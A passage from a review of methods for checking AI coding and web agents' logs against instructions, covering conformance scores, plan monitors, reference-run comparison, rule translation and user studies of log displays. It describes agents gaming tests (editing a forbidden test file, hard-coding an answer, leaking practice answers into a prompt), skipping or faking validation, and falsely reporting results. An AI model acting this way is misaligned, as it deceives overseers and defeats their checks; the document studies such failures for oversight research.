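Elkoussy and Perez also combine the verdicts into a compliance score:

C = 1 − (total weight of the broken rules) / (total weight of all rules)

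If the invented run were checked against ten equally weighted rules and broke only the one about test files, it would score 0.9. The score is useful for training, where an agent can earn partial credit, but Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge that it depends strongly on the weights. An overseer learns more from the list of broken rules than from the score.

### Aligning a run with an allowed sequence

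Suppose a team wants every fix to follow the sequence read, edit source, run tests, submit. An alignment can match a run to this sequence just as it matches events to the patterns of known steps. Here an event without a step costs 1, and so does a step without an event. For events 8 to 13 of the invented run, one alignment with the lowest total cost is:

| Event | What the agent did | Step in the allowed sequence | Cost |
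|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | read dates.py | read | 0 |
| 9 | edit dates.py | edit source | 0 |
| 10 | test: one test fails | run tests | 0 |
| 11 | edit test_dates.py | none | 1 |
| 12 | test: all tests pass | none | 1 |
| 13 | submit the finished work | submit | 0 |

Two events have no counterpart, so the cost is 2. Fitness puts this cost on a scale from 0 to 1 by dividing it by the cost of an alignment in which nothing matches. In that case all six events and all four steps would stand alone, at a cost of 10:

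fitness = 1 − cost / (number of events + number of steps in the shortest allowed sequence)

= 1 − 2 / (6 + 4) = 0.8

The algorithm could have chosen an equally good alignment that pairs "run tests" with event 12 and leaves events 10 and 11 unmatched. Both alignments show the forbidden edit as a deviation, but the first also shows the successful test as superfluous, while the second shows the failed test as superfluous. Readers should therefore also look at the events around a deviation.

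The fitness score on its own hides which deviation mattered. These three runs all depart from the same allowed sequence:

| Run | Cost | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| read, edit source, run tests, edit test, run tests, submit | 2 | 0.80 |
| read, search, read, edit source, run tests, submit | 2 | 0.80 |
| read, edit source, submit | 1 | 0.86 |

The second agent only looked around a little more before its edit, but it gets the same score as the agent that changed the test. The third agent scores highest even though it never tested its work. The problem is worse in long runs. If the allowed sequence may repeat its steps, a run with 1,000 matching events and one forbidden edit has a fitness of 1 − 1/(1,001 + 4), or about 0.999.

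An operator can give serious deviations a higher penalty. If the penalty for a test edit is 10, the example's total penalty rises to 11 out of a possible 19, and its fitness falls to 0.42. But the operator has to know in advance that test edits matter, and could then detect them directly with a rule against them.

Alignments are more useful for work with a fixed procedure, such as processing refunds, because they also reveal deviations that nobody thought to forbid. Declarative rules are better for open-ended work, where nearly every run departs from any fixed sequence and most departures are harmless.

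### Checking an agent against its plan

Liu and colleagues use a looser standard than a fixed sequence of events. SWE-agent's instructions tell it to find the relevant code, reproduce the fault, make the fix and test it. They label these steps as three ordered phases, localisation (L), patching (P) and validation (V). An agent may return to an earlier phase, but skipping a phase or starting one too early counts as a violation. Devstral's run L₅P₅LPV therefore complies. DeepSeek's run L₆P is a violation because it has no validation, and PLV would be one because it starts with patching.

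A program that checks logs from stronger models should allow for returns to earlier phases. Claude Sonnet 4 often goes straight from localisation to validation, which looks like a skipped patch if the program checks only that transition. According to Liu and colleagues, such agents go back to review their patch and the code it affects before testing it.

In the invented run, the agent follows the plan but makes the forbidden edit in the last phase. Checking the log against the plan therefore doesn't show whether the agent followed the user's instruction.

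The online monitor that interrupts repeated cycles also enforces this plan. If an agent tries to submit a patch it hasn't tested, the monitor removes the submission from the agent's history and sends a message that names the skipped phase. Liu and colleagues report how often SWE-agent broke the plan with and without the monitor:

| Model | Problems | Runs with violations, no monitor | Runs with violations, monitor on |
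|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17 | 52.9% | 17.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23 | 73.9% | 17.4% |
| Devstral Small | 46 | 37.0% | 8.9% |

These rates don't show how often agents break the plan in ordinary use, because the researchers chose problems on which a run had already gone wrong. They started with 153 such problems, repeated each three times, and kept the 86 on which the trouble recurred at least twice.

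The paper reports that the monitor raised the resolution rate by 11.9% on average, but these are percentage points, equivalent to about ten more solved problems out of 86. It also states that 94.1% of the runs became unproblematic, but this matches the detailed results only for repeated cycles, since about 11 runs still broke the plan.

Liu and colleagues suspect that agents resist the plan because they sometimes consider a fix good enough and submit it untested even after a reminder. A reminder can also lead to a token check, because the monitor counts any Python script after the first code change as validation, even one that tests nothing. A stricter monitor could require the agent to run and pass the project's existing tests without changing them.

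### Comparing a run with other runs

If nobody has written down a procedure, earlier runs of the same task can serve as the standard. AgentLens, by Sahoo and colleagues, builds a reference graph for each task from runs whose final patch passed the tests. The graph branches where these runs differ. Equivalent actions, such as the same search made by two agents with different tools, become one point in the graph. The system never compares a run with a graph that includes that run.

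AgentLens then gives the run a quality score from 0 to 100. Half the score depends on how much of the closest known route the run covers and on whether its stages follow a coherent order. Most of the rest comes from other comparisons with the reference, and passing the tests adds ten points. Sahoo and colleagues call a passing run with a score below 47 a "lucky pass".

Of the 1,136 passing runs they scored, on 47 tasks, 122 (10.7%) fell below that line. They sorted these runs into five groups:

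| Type of lucky pass | Runs |
|---|---|
| Repeated, poorly organised attempts until one worked | 42 |
| A partial fix that passed because the tests had gaps | 41 |
| A short run with no verification | 19 |
| A valid solution by a different route | 15 |
| Very long, unfocused exploration | 5 |

The 15 valid solutions were hardly lucky, and excluding them lowers the share to 9.4%. The rate ranged from 0.5% of passing runs for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 18.7%. Opus 4.6 produced a disproportionate number of the short runs without verification.

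The overall share depends heavily on the cutoff of 47. Sahoo and colleagues took this cutoff from a pilot study of a related score, where it best separated passing runs from failing ones, and applied it to the quality score. That doesn't show that 47 is the right cutoff between sound passes and lucky ones. The groups are more informative than the total, because a reader can check in the log whether an agent ran any tests.

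A low score also means that a run was unlike other successful runs, not that it broke an instruction. A common violation would look normal, as it would on a process map, so an operator should remove every run that breaks an explicit rule before building a reference graph.

TraceProbe, by Shu and colleagues, compares a run with a single reference run. It finds the longest series of actions that occurs in the same order in both runs, allowing other actions in between. Two actions match only if they have compatible types, targets and effects. It groups the remaining actions into blocks and uses fixed thresholds to rate how closely the runs match in which files they used, how stable their edits were and how they finished.

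Any such rating depends on the choice of reference. Shu and colleagues repeated the comparison on 435 tasks, using each task's shortest successful run as the reference instead of a fixed one. The switch changed the rating for edits in 22.1% of comparisons, for how the runs finished in 8.7%, and for files in only 0.69%.

The last figure offers limited reassurance because few ratings could get worse. With GPT-5.4 in both tools, OpenCode runs differed from the Codex reference runs over files in 93.0% of comparisons. The corresponding figure for Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenCode and Claude Code was 18.6%.

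The comparison is more useful for finding where a failed run went wrong. Shu and colleagues compared failed and successful runs on the same tasks. The functions the agent worked on typically first differed about 20 steps before the failed run ended. A person could start reading there, although the difference doesn't prove what caused the failure.

TraceProbe also has a rule that checks the agent's account against the log. It flags a run if the final text contains a word such as "fixed" or "done" but no test passed after the last source edit. It flagged 9.5% of failed runs and 7.6% of resolved ones. The small gap is unsurprising because TraceProbe rarely recognises a passing test, so it would flag nearly any run whose final text uses one of those words. The rule could be valuable if TraceProbe recognised test results better, but it would still not flag the invented run, where the tests passed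 after the last edit.

### Turning an instruction into a rule

Before a program can check a log against the instruction "Leave the tests alone", someone has to specify which files and actions it covers. A rule against editing files whose names begin with "test_" catches event 11. It would miss a change to a settings file that makes the test software skip the failing test, and it would flag new tests as well as existing ones. A rule covering every file that can affect a test result would catch the settings change but cause more false alarms.

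Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, studied how many real instructions a program can check. They collected 621 versions of files, such as AGENTS.md, that developers use to give coding agents standing instructions. A small language model extracted 14,902 possible instructions and classified 44.0% of them as explicit, possible for an agent to carry out, and checkable from the files the agent produced. In a sample that a researcher checked by hand, the share was 27.7%, because the model tended to classify too many instructions as checkable.

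An action log would make it possible to check some instructions that can't be checked from the finished files. Voria and colleagues give the example of "run the linter", which tells the agent to use a program that looks for errors and poor style in code. The finished files don't show whether the agent did this, but the log records the command. Instructions about building and running software made up 8.8% of the explicit instructions that an agent could carry out, but only 2.9% of those that could be checked from the files. They may be among the easiest to check in a log.

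The researchers had a second model turn each instruction into ten candidate scripts. The same model also invented ten pairs of code changes per instruction, with one change in each pair that followed the instruction and one that broke it. The researchers accepted a script if it handled at least two pairs correctly and another script gave mostly the same results. This produced scripts for 4,123 of 6,552 instructions, or 62.9%. Two pairs out of ten is a lenient threshold, and if the model misread an instruction, it could repeat the mistake in both the scripts and the examples.

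Scripts written by models also tend to report that an agent complied whenever they find no violation, even if the instruction was irrelevant to the change. The researchers therefore ran each script only on changes to relevant types of file. They found that agents complied more often than not, but followed many instructions either consistently or almost never. Small samples may explain part of this split. Half of the instructions applied to three changes or fewer, and 26.3% applied to only one, so their compliance rate could only be 0% or 100%.

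A smaller test shows translation errors more directly. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) used 20 rules extracted from a customer-service policy for a simulated telecom company, and human auditors had to repair two of them. Of 456 runs with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 452 broke the same formatting rule, so the paper counted that rule separately. Otherwise a summary would have shown violations in almost every run and hidden the serious ones. Four of the rules also relied on information about the customer's fault that the agent didn't have, so breaking them doesn't necessarily mean the agent ignored an instruction.

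Researchers have tried several ways to make translation more reliable:

- *ContextCov* (2026) has a coding agent write each check, try it on examples from the project and revise it if it seems to cause false alarms. For instructions about the meaning of a software design, it writes guidance for a reviewer instead of code.
- *MANTRA* has a language model describe the policy separately in a formal language, which gives a logic solver something to compare the checks with.
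- Elkoussy and Perez avoid translation by having people write rules directly in terms of tools and their arguments.

Writing rules by hand takes more work, but it leaves less room for a model to misread the instruction. A practical compromise is to have a model draft the rule and the user approve it before the run. Someone who wrote "leave the tests alone" can read "No changes to existing files in the tests folder" in a few seconds and correct it if necessary. As with patterns, the agent that will do the work shouldn't write the rule.

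Sometimes a policy is written after the run, for example when an incident reveals a new danger. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) proposes that one language model write a ledger of each stored run, which another model can check against new policies. In a test with eight policies, this took about a fifth as many tokens as rereading the runs for each policy. But because the ledger is written before the new policies, it may omit a detail needed to check one of them. If a program can check the new policy, keeping the full log and running the check on that is safer.

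### What a log cannot settle

Even a well-written rule covers only the part of an instruction that events can confirm:

| Instruction | What the log can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the tests alone | The agent edited test_dates.py in event 11 | Whether the test was wrong and the user would have welcomed the change |
| Fix the date bug | A test failed before and passes now | Whether other dates also work |
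| Ask before deleting files | The agent asked, a person replied, and the agent then deleted a file | Whether the reply covered that file |
| Keep the change small | How many files and lines the agent changed | Whether a smaller change would have worked |

Suppose in event 11 the agent changed the expected result for "03/04/2026" from 3 April to 4 March. If the user's customers write the month first, the old test was wrong, and the user might agree with the edit. The log can't show which format the customers use, but it does show that the edit violated the instruction as written. A program should report the violation without deciding whether it was justified. The agent's explanation may help the user decide that, but the user doesn't have to rely on the agent to learn that the edit happened.

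An agent can also obey every rule and still defeat the purpose of the request. Instead of editing the test, it could have made parse_date return the expected answer for the one date in the test, leaving the bug in place for all others. No test file would change, a test run would follow every edit, and the tests would pass before the agent submitted. The run would match the team's allowed sequence, so its fitness would be 1. Someone would have to read the edit to notice the problem, and they would have little reason to read it if the report showed no violations.

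## Do people judge agent runs better with a shortened log?

Researchers have tested several displays of agent runs on small groups of people. Readers looked up facts faster and more accurately when a display organised the log, but there is much less evidence that they caught more errors. In one experiment, an improved display made people more confident when they missed an error. Studies need to test whether readers can look up facts, such as which files the agent changed, separately from whether they can tell if the agent did anything wrong, because a display that makes facts easy to look up can still hide a violation. A display can also save time or raise confidence without making judgements more accurate.

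### Looking up facts

Three studies asked people questions about agent runs and compared an organised display with an ordinary log viewer. Jyu and colleagues compared their graph viewer with SWE-agent's command-line viewer. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compared VibeTrace, which draws the actions in each subtask as a small flow diagram, with OpenCode's own logs. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) compared an interface that has separate views of a run's activity, timing, files and commands with the Hermes agent's standard dashboard.

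| Study | People | Correct with ordinary viewer | Correct with organised display | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jyu and colleagues | 5 | 8% | 84% | Not reported |
| Yan and colleagues | 20 | 76% | 95% | 99.7 s, down to 44.0 s |
| Zhao and colleagues | 8 | 80% | 93% | 145 s, down to 90 s |

Much of the gain in the first row (from 2 correct answers out of 25 to 21) is due to the tasks. Participants had ten minutes to complete five searches of a set of 25 runs. They had to find one run with a command repeated at least 20 times, one with a recorded thought longer than 700 characters, and three others with similar features. Opening every run for each search would have left less than five seconds per run, so it isn't surprising that nobody finished with the command-line viewer. Three people finished with the graph viewer, in five to eight minutes.

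The graph viewer also suits these searches unusually well because its merged nodes make repeated commands easy to spot and its larger arrowheads mark longer thoughts. Everyone used the command-line viewer first, so practice may have helped them with the graph. Jyu and colleagues acknowledge both problems. A program could have answered most of the questions in seconds, and none was about whether an agent had done anything wrong.

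VibeTrace is a better test of mechanical abstraction. It sorts actions into 12 types taken from OpenCode's own records, draws longer actions as larger nodes and marks failed actions in red. The study aimed to test how well people understood a run and located errors, and the overall accuracy in the table combines the two. Red marks make errors that the software reported, such as a failed command, easy to find. They would not help with the forbidden edit in the invented run, because that edit succeeded.

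Zhao and colleagues ran the most carefully controlled comparison. Both interfaces contained the same kinds of information, and the quiz included directions on where to look, so the difference probably comes from how each interface arranged the run. Each person answered 14 or 15 questions about one run in each interface, and half of them started with the new one. The gain was clearest for questions about how the agent had spent its time. The reported p-value of 0.008 is the lowest possible for this test with eight people, so all eight were faster on these questions.

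The gain in accuracy is less certain. One participant scored only 50% with the standard dashboard, while the other seven averaged about 84%. After the study, the researchers had to drop one question because it had no correct answer and accept a second interpretation of two others. The runs lasted only 19 to 40 minutes, so people can disagree about basic facts even when the log is short.

One of these runs would have been a good test of how well participants could check an agent's work. The agent was asked to improve a prompt for answering medical questions. It broke its instructions by writing the answers to its practice questions into the prompt, which then scored 100% on those questions but 42% on the final test. Zhao and colleagues do not report whether participants noticed.

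Participants also said the new interface took less effort and was less frustrating. *TraceView* (2026), which describes a tool for labelling and graphing program-repair runs, reports similar approval from five researchers, but its survey asked for their opinions and did not measure their performance.

### Finding errors

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies on whether people catch an agent's mistakes. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, whose agent browses the web and runs code. Magentic-UI lists each action in text that includes the agent's own explanations, along with summaries and screenshots.

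In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could correct it as it worked. Leaving out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, the results were:

| Task | Attempts | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Put a pizza in a restaurant's online cart | 9 | 1 |
| List every tuna appetiser on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
| Work out a family's savings from annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

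In the pizza failure, the agent wrote that it had added three items. The participant believed this, although the cart in the browser held only two. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right total.

Many participants checked only the final answer or opened the details only if the answer looked wrong. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway. Readers with these habits may never open the links in a shortened log.

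For the second study, the researchers made three short displays by hand and asked people to judge whether the answers from finished runs were correct:

- **Flowchart:** the agent's main actions in order.
- **Citation:** a short text that justifies the answer and links to screenshots.
- **Specification:** a checklist of requirements for a correct answer, followed by the assumptions the agent made, for example that a family buying museum membership won't bring guests.

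The full Magentic-UI record was available next to each display. The results were:

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 of 23 judgements, so the best and worst displays differ by only six judgements. Each display also had its own three tasks, and the specification may have had easier ones. People spent longer with the specification and consulted the full record more often (eight times, against four for the flowchart and two for the citation display), so some of its advantage may come from extra checking. Participants could also answer that there was too little information, and the researchers decided for which tasks to accept that answer.

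The result is still a reason for caution about process maps and phase strings because, like the flowchart, they list an agent's actions in order. The specification is closer to a conformance report, because it starts from what a correct result requires. However, the researchers ticked a requirement whenever the agent claimed in its record to have met it, even if the claim was false. A conformance check should tick requirements more reliably, but none of the three studies tested a list produced by one.

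### Why a reasonable process misleads

Six of the 12 participants in the second study said they accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". But good and bad runs can easily have the same outline. For example, an agent that copies the wrong row from the right price list has the same flowchart as one that copies the right row.

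The invented run's phase string has this problem too. Readers who see sensible debugging in L₅PVLPV₃ may feel they have checked the run when they have checked only the order of its phases.

Evidence can have the same effect. Four participants accepted wrong answers partly because the display showed evidence for those answers. One of the four said it was the information they would have relied on themselves. Others missed errors because they didn't look at every screenshot attached to a claim.

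An outline helps readers notice a missing step. One task depended on whether a reviewer had a child, and a participant correctly rejected the agent's answer because the agent had never read the reviews. Participants also struggled when a display showed too little of the process, and one described the context in the specification as "very torn apart". A shortened log therefore needs to show the order of events, but the order is better evidence that the agent skipped a step than that it did each step properly.

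Suh and colleagues heard similar stories when they interviewed 12 researchers and engineers before building Atlas. One had confirmed that an agent followed the intended plan, but later found a coding error that affected the result. Another found that a single wrong condition in the code had invalidated a whole experiment, but only because they knew the field well enough to suspect the result.

People may also prefer to read one display but think they need another for checking. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked participants to rank the three displays and the full Magentic-UI record. The full record came last on average for general preference, but first for checking an answer because of its detail.

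### Faster and more confident, but no better at finding errors

The third study tested a new display that combined the full record with requirements and assumptions, each linked to highlighted passages and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the new display and four with a copy of the ordinary Magentic-UI display. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could search the web freely and had about five minutes per answer.

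Accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, or from 35 to 37 correct judgements out of 48. The paper reports such changes as Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual results, with a correction for small samples:

g = (1 − 3 / (4·df − 1)) · (M_new − M_old) / s

M_new and M_old are the averages, s is the standard deviation within the two groups combined, and df is the number of measurements minus two. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 229.6 seconds on average with the new display and 270.8 with the old one. The standard deviation was 61.7 seconds and there were 26 such judgements, so df is 24:

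g = (1 − 3/95) · (229.6 − 270.8) / 61.7 ≈ −0.65

If the times follow a bell curve, a typical judgement with the new display was faster than about three quarters of those with the old one. But the 95% confidence interval, −1.54 to 0.12, includes zero, so the time saving could be due to chance. For accuracy, g was 0.18, with an interval from −0.52 to 0.94, so the effect could be anything from a moderate decline to a large improvement.

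The published percentages and averages are enough to work out how many judgements of each kind participants made. Confidence is on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Agent's answer and participant's judgement | Old display: number | Old display: confidence | New display: number | New display: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, rejected | 13 | 3.54 | 13 | 4.23 |
| Wrong, accepted | 11 | 3.64 | 11 | 4.82 |
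| Right, accepted | 22 | 5.05 | 24 | 4.71 |
| Right, rejected | 2 | 1.50 | 0 | none |

Participants therefore caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. Their accuracy rose only because they accepted two more right answers with the new display. The new display was possibly faster for catching an agent's errors, but no more effective.

More troubling, when participants missed an error, their average confidence was higher with the new display (4.82) than with the old one (3.64). This effect was large (g = 0.85), although its interval, from 0.01 to 1.88, only just excludes zero. With the old display, people were much less confident about the wrong answers they accepted than about the right ones, so a supervisor could have used low confidence to choose which cases to recheck, whereas with the new display, confidence was about the same for both.

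Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green check marks may have contributed. As in the earlier study, the marks reflected what the agent claimed, even when it was false. Participants also tended to check what was easy to verify, such as arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. One participant accepted an answer because the planning steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense, so a sensible-looking checklist can make people trust an answer just as a sensible-looking process can.

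The experiment may also understate how much a display matters in practice. Many participants used the web to do the task themselves, which the researchers think may have evened out accuracy between the displays. Several said they would not make this effort in everyday life, especially when little was at stake. They would then depend more on the display.

### What the Atlas ratings measure

Suh and colleagues asked 14 researchers to each review two long agent runs on questions from their own work. Participants reviewed one run in Atlas and the other in an ordinary workspace with a chat panel and a document viewer. Atlas shows the run as a tree that relies heavily on the agent's notes about its decisions. Both interfaces included the complete transcript. Suh's team alternated the order and gave participants 20 minutes for each review.

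The median ratings were clearly better for Atlas:

| What participants rated | Ordinary workspace | Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding what the agent decided and why (1 to 7) | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| Making sense of what the run produced (1 to 7) | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Workload (0 to 20, lower is better) | 12.0 | 8.8 |

These ratings show that people found the run easier to follow, and participants' comments support this. The ordinary workspace also described the directions the agent had considered and dropped, but many participants couldn't find them in the long text. In Atlas, eight participants treated these directions as ideas for further work.

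Suh and colleagues didn't measure whether participants understood the runs correctly. As part of the review, participants had to find a decision they disagreed with and explain whether the agent's reasoning was sound, but the study reports no scores for these explanations. Suh and colleagues state that their results don't establish that Atlas makes verification more accurate. Some participants found both interfaces equally useful for some questions that depended on scientific judgement, such as whether findings contradicted one another.

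The most consistent result was that every participant reported greater confidence in identifying next steps with Atlas. Participants rated this confidence by whether they could defend their understanding of the run to a colleague and would be comfortable building on its results. Their confidence may have been justified, but in the Magentic-UI experiment confidence rose without any improvement in finding errors.

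Confidence also affects how closely people supervise an agent. All 12 people interviewed before the study said they delegated more when they could see that the agent's decisions were relevant and productive. One of them followed the agent's top recommendation about 80% of the time when it presented its options with reasons. If a display makes people more willing to delegate, its designers should test whether it also helps users notice when the agent is wrong.

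### Reading, checking and a missing comparison

Looking up a fact is easier than checking a run, partly because the reader knows from the question what to look for. With the eight template sentences for the invented run, a reader could answer "Did the agent edit test_dates.py?" in seconds. If the question is only "Is this work acceptable?", readers must first remember that edits to test files matter. The specification display may have done well because it showed readers such specific questions. This is a reason to place the user's instructions next to a shortened log, with the result of each check, though there is still little evidence that this helps.

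Fixed rules can't supply everything that helped in these studies. Six participants in the second Magentic-UI study praised the list of assumptions, and two used it to find errors. Many assumptions leave no event in the log. For example, the aquarium charged different prices to residents of Washington State, and the agent assumed that the family lived elsewhere, so it left a box unticked on the website. A rule can report an unticked box only if someone anticipated it. Otherwise a person or a language model has to infer the assumption.

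Some judgements also depend on what the user wants. One participant asked for six recipes, received five and considered that good enough. Three participants noticed that the aquarium's daily price varied, and they disagreed on whether to use the average, the highest or only the weekend price. A good log would at least show which price the agent used.

None of these studies compares a mechanically shortened log with a model-written summary of the same run. The closest evidence is from Yan and colleagues, who interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents. Participants questioned whether agent-written summaries were reliable and preferred displays based on observable actions. That is a good reason to build such displays, but it doesn't show that people catch more errors with them.

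A direct test would use runs with known violations and show each one as a raw log, a mechanically shortened log or a model-written summary. Participants would decide whether the agent had followed its instructions, and researchers would record their time and confidence. The researchers would score faulty and sound runs separately, because a reader who rejects everything catches every violation. Most participants in existing studies have been developers, researchers or employees of technology companies, so the test should include people with less technical experience. It should also use longer runs, since even those in the Atlas study lasted at most about two hours.

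Such a test would have to be much larger than the existing ones. In the third Magentic-UI study, participants caught 54% of violations, and there were 24 judgements of faulty runs per display. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 54% to 75%, researchers would need about 80 such judgements for each type of log. They would need even more if each participant judged several runs, because one person's judgements aren't independent. A realistic test would also need mostly faultless runs, because people who expect few violations probably look less carefully than people who know that half of the answers are wrong. If only one run in ten were faulty, researchers would need about 800 judgements for each type of log to get 80 of faulty runs.
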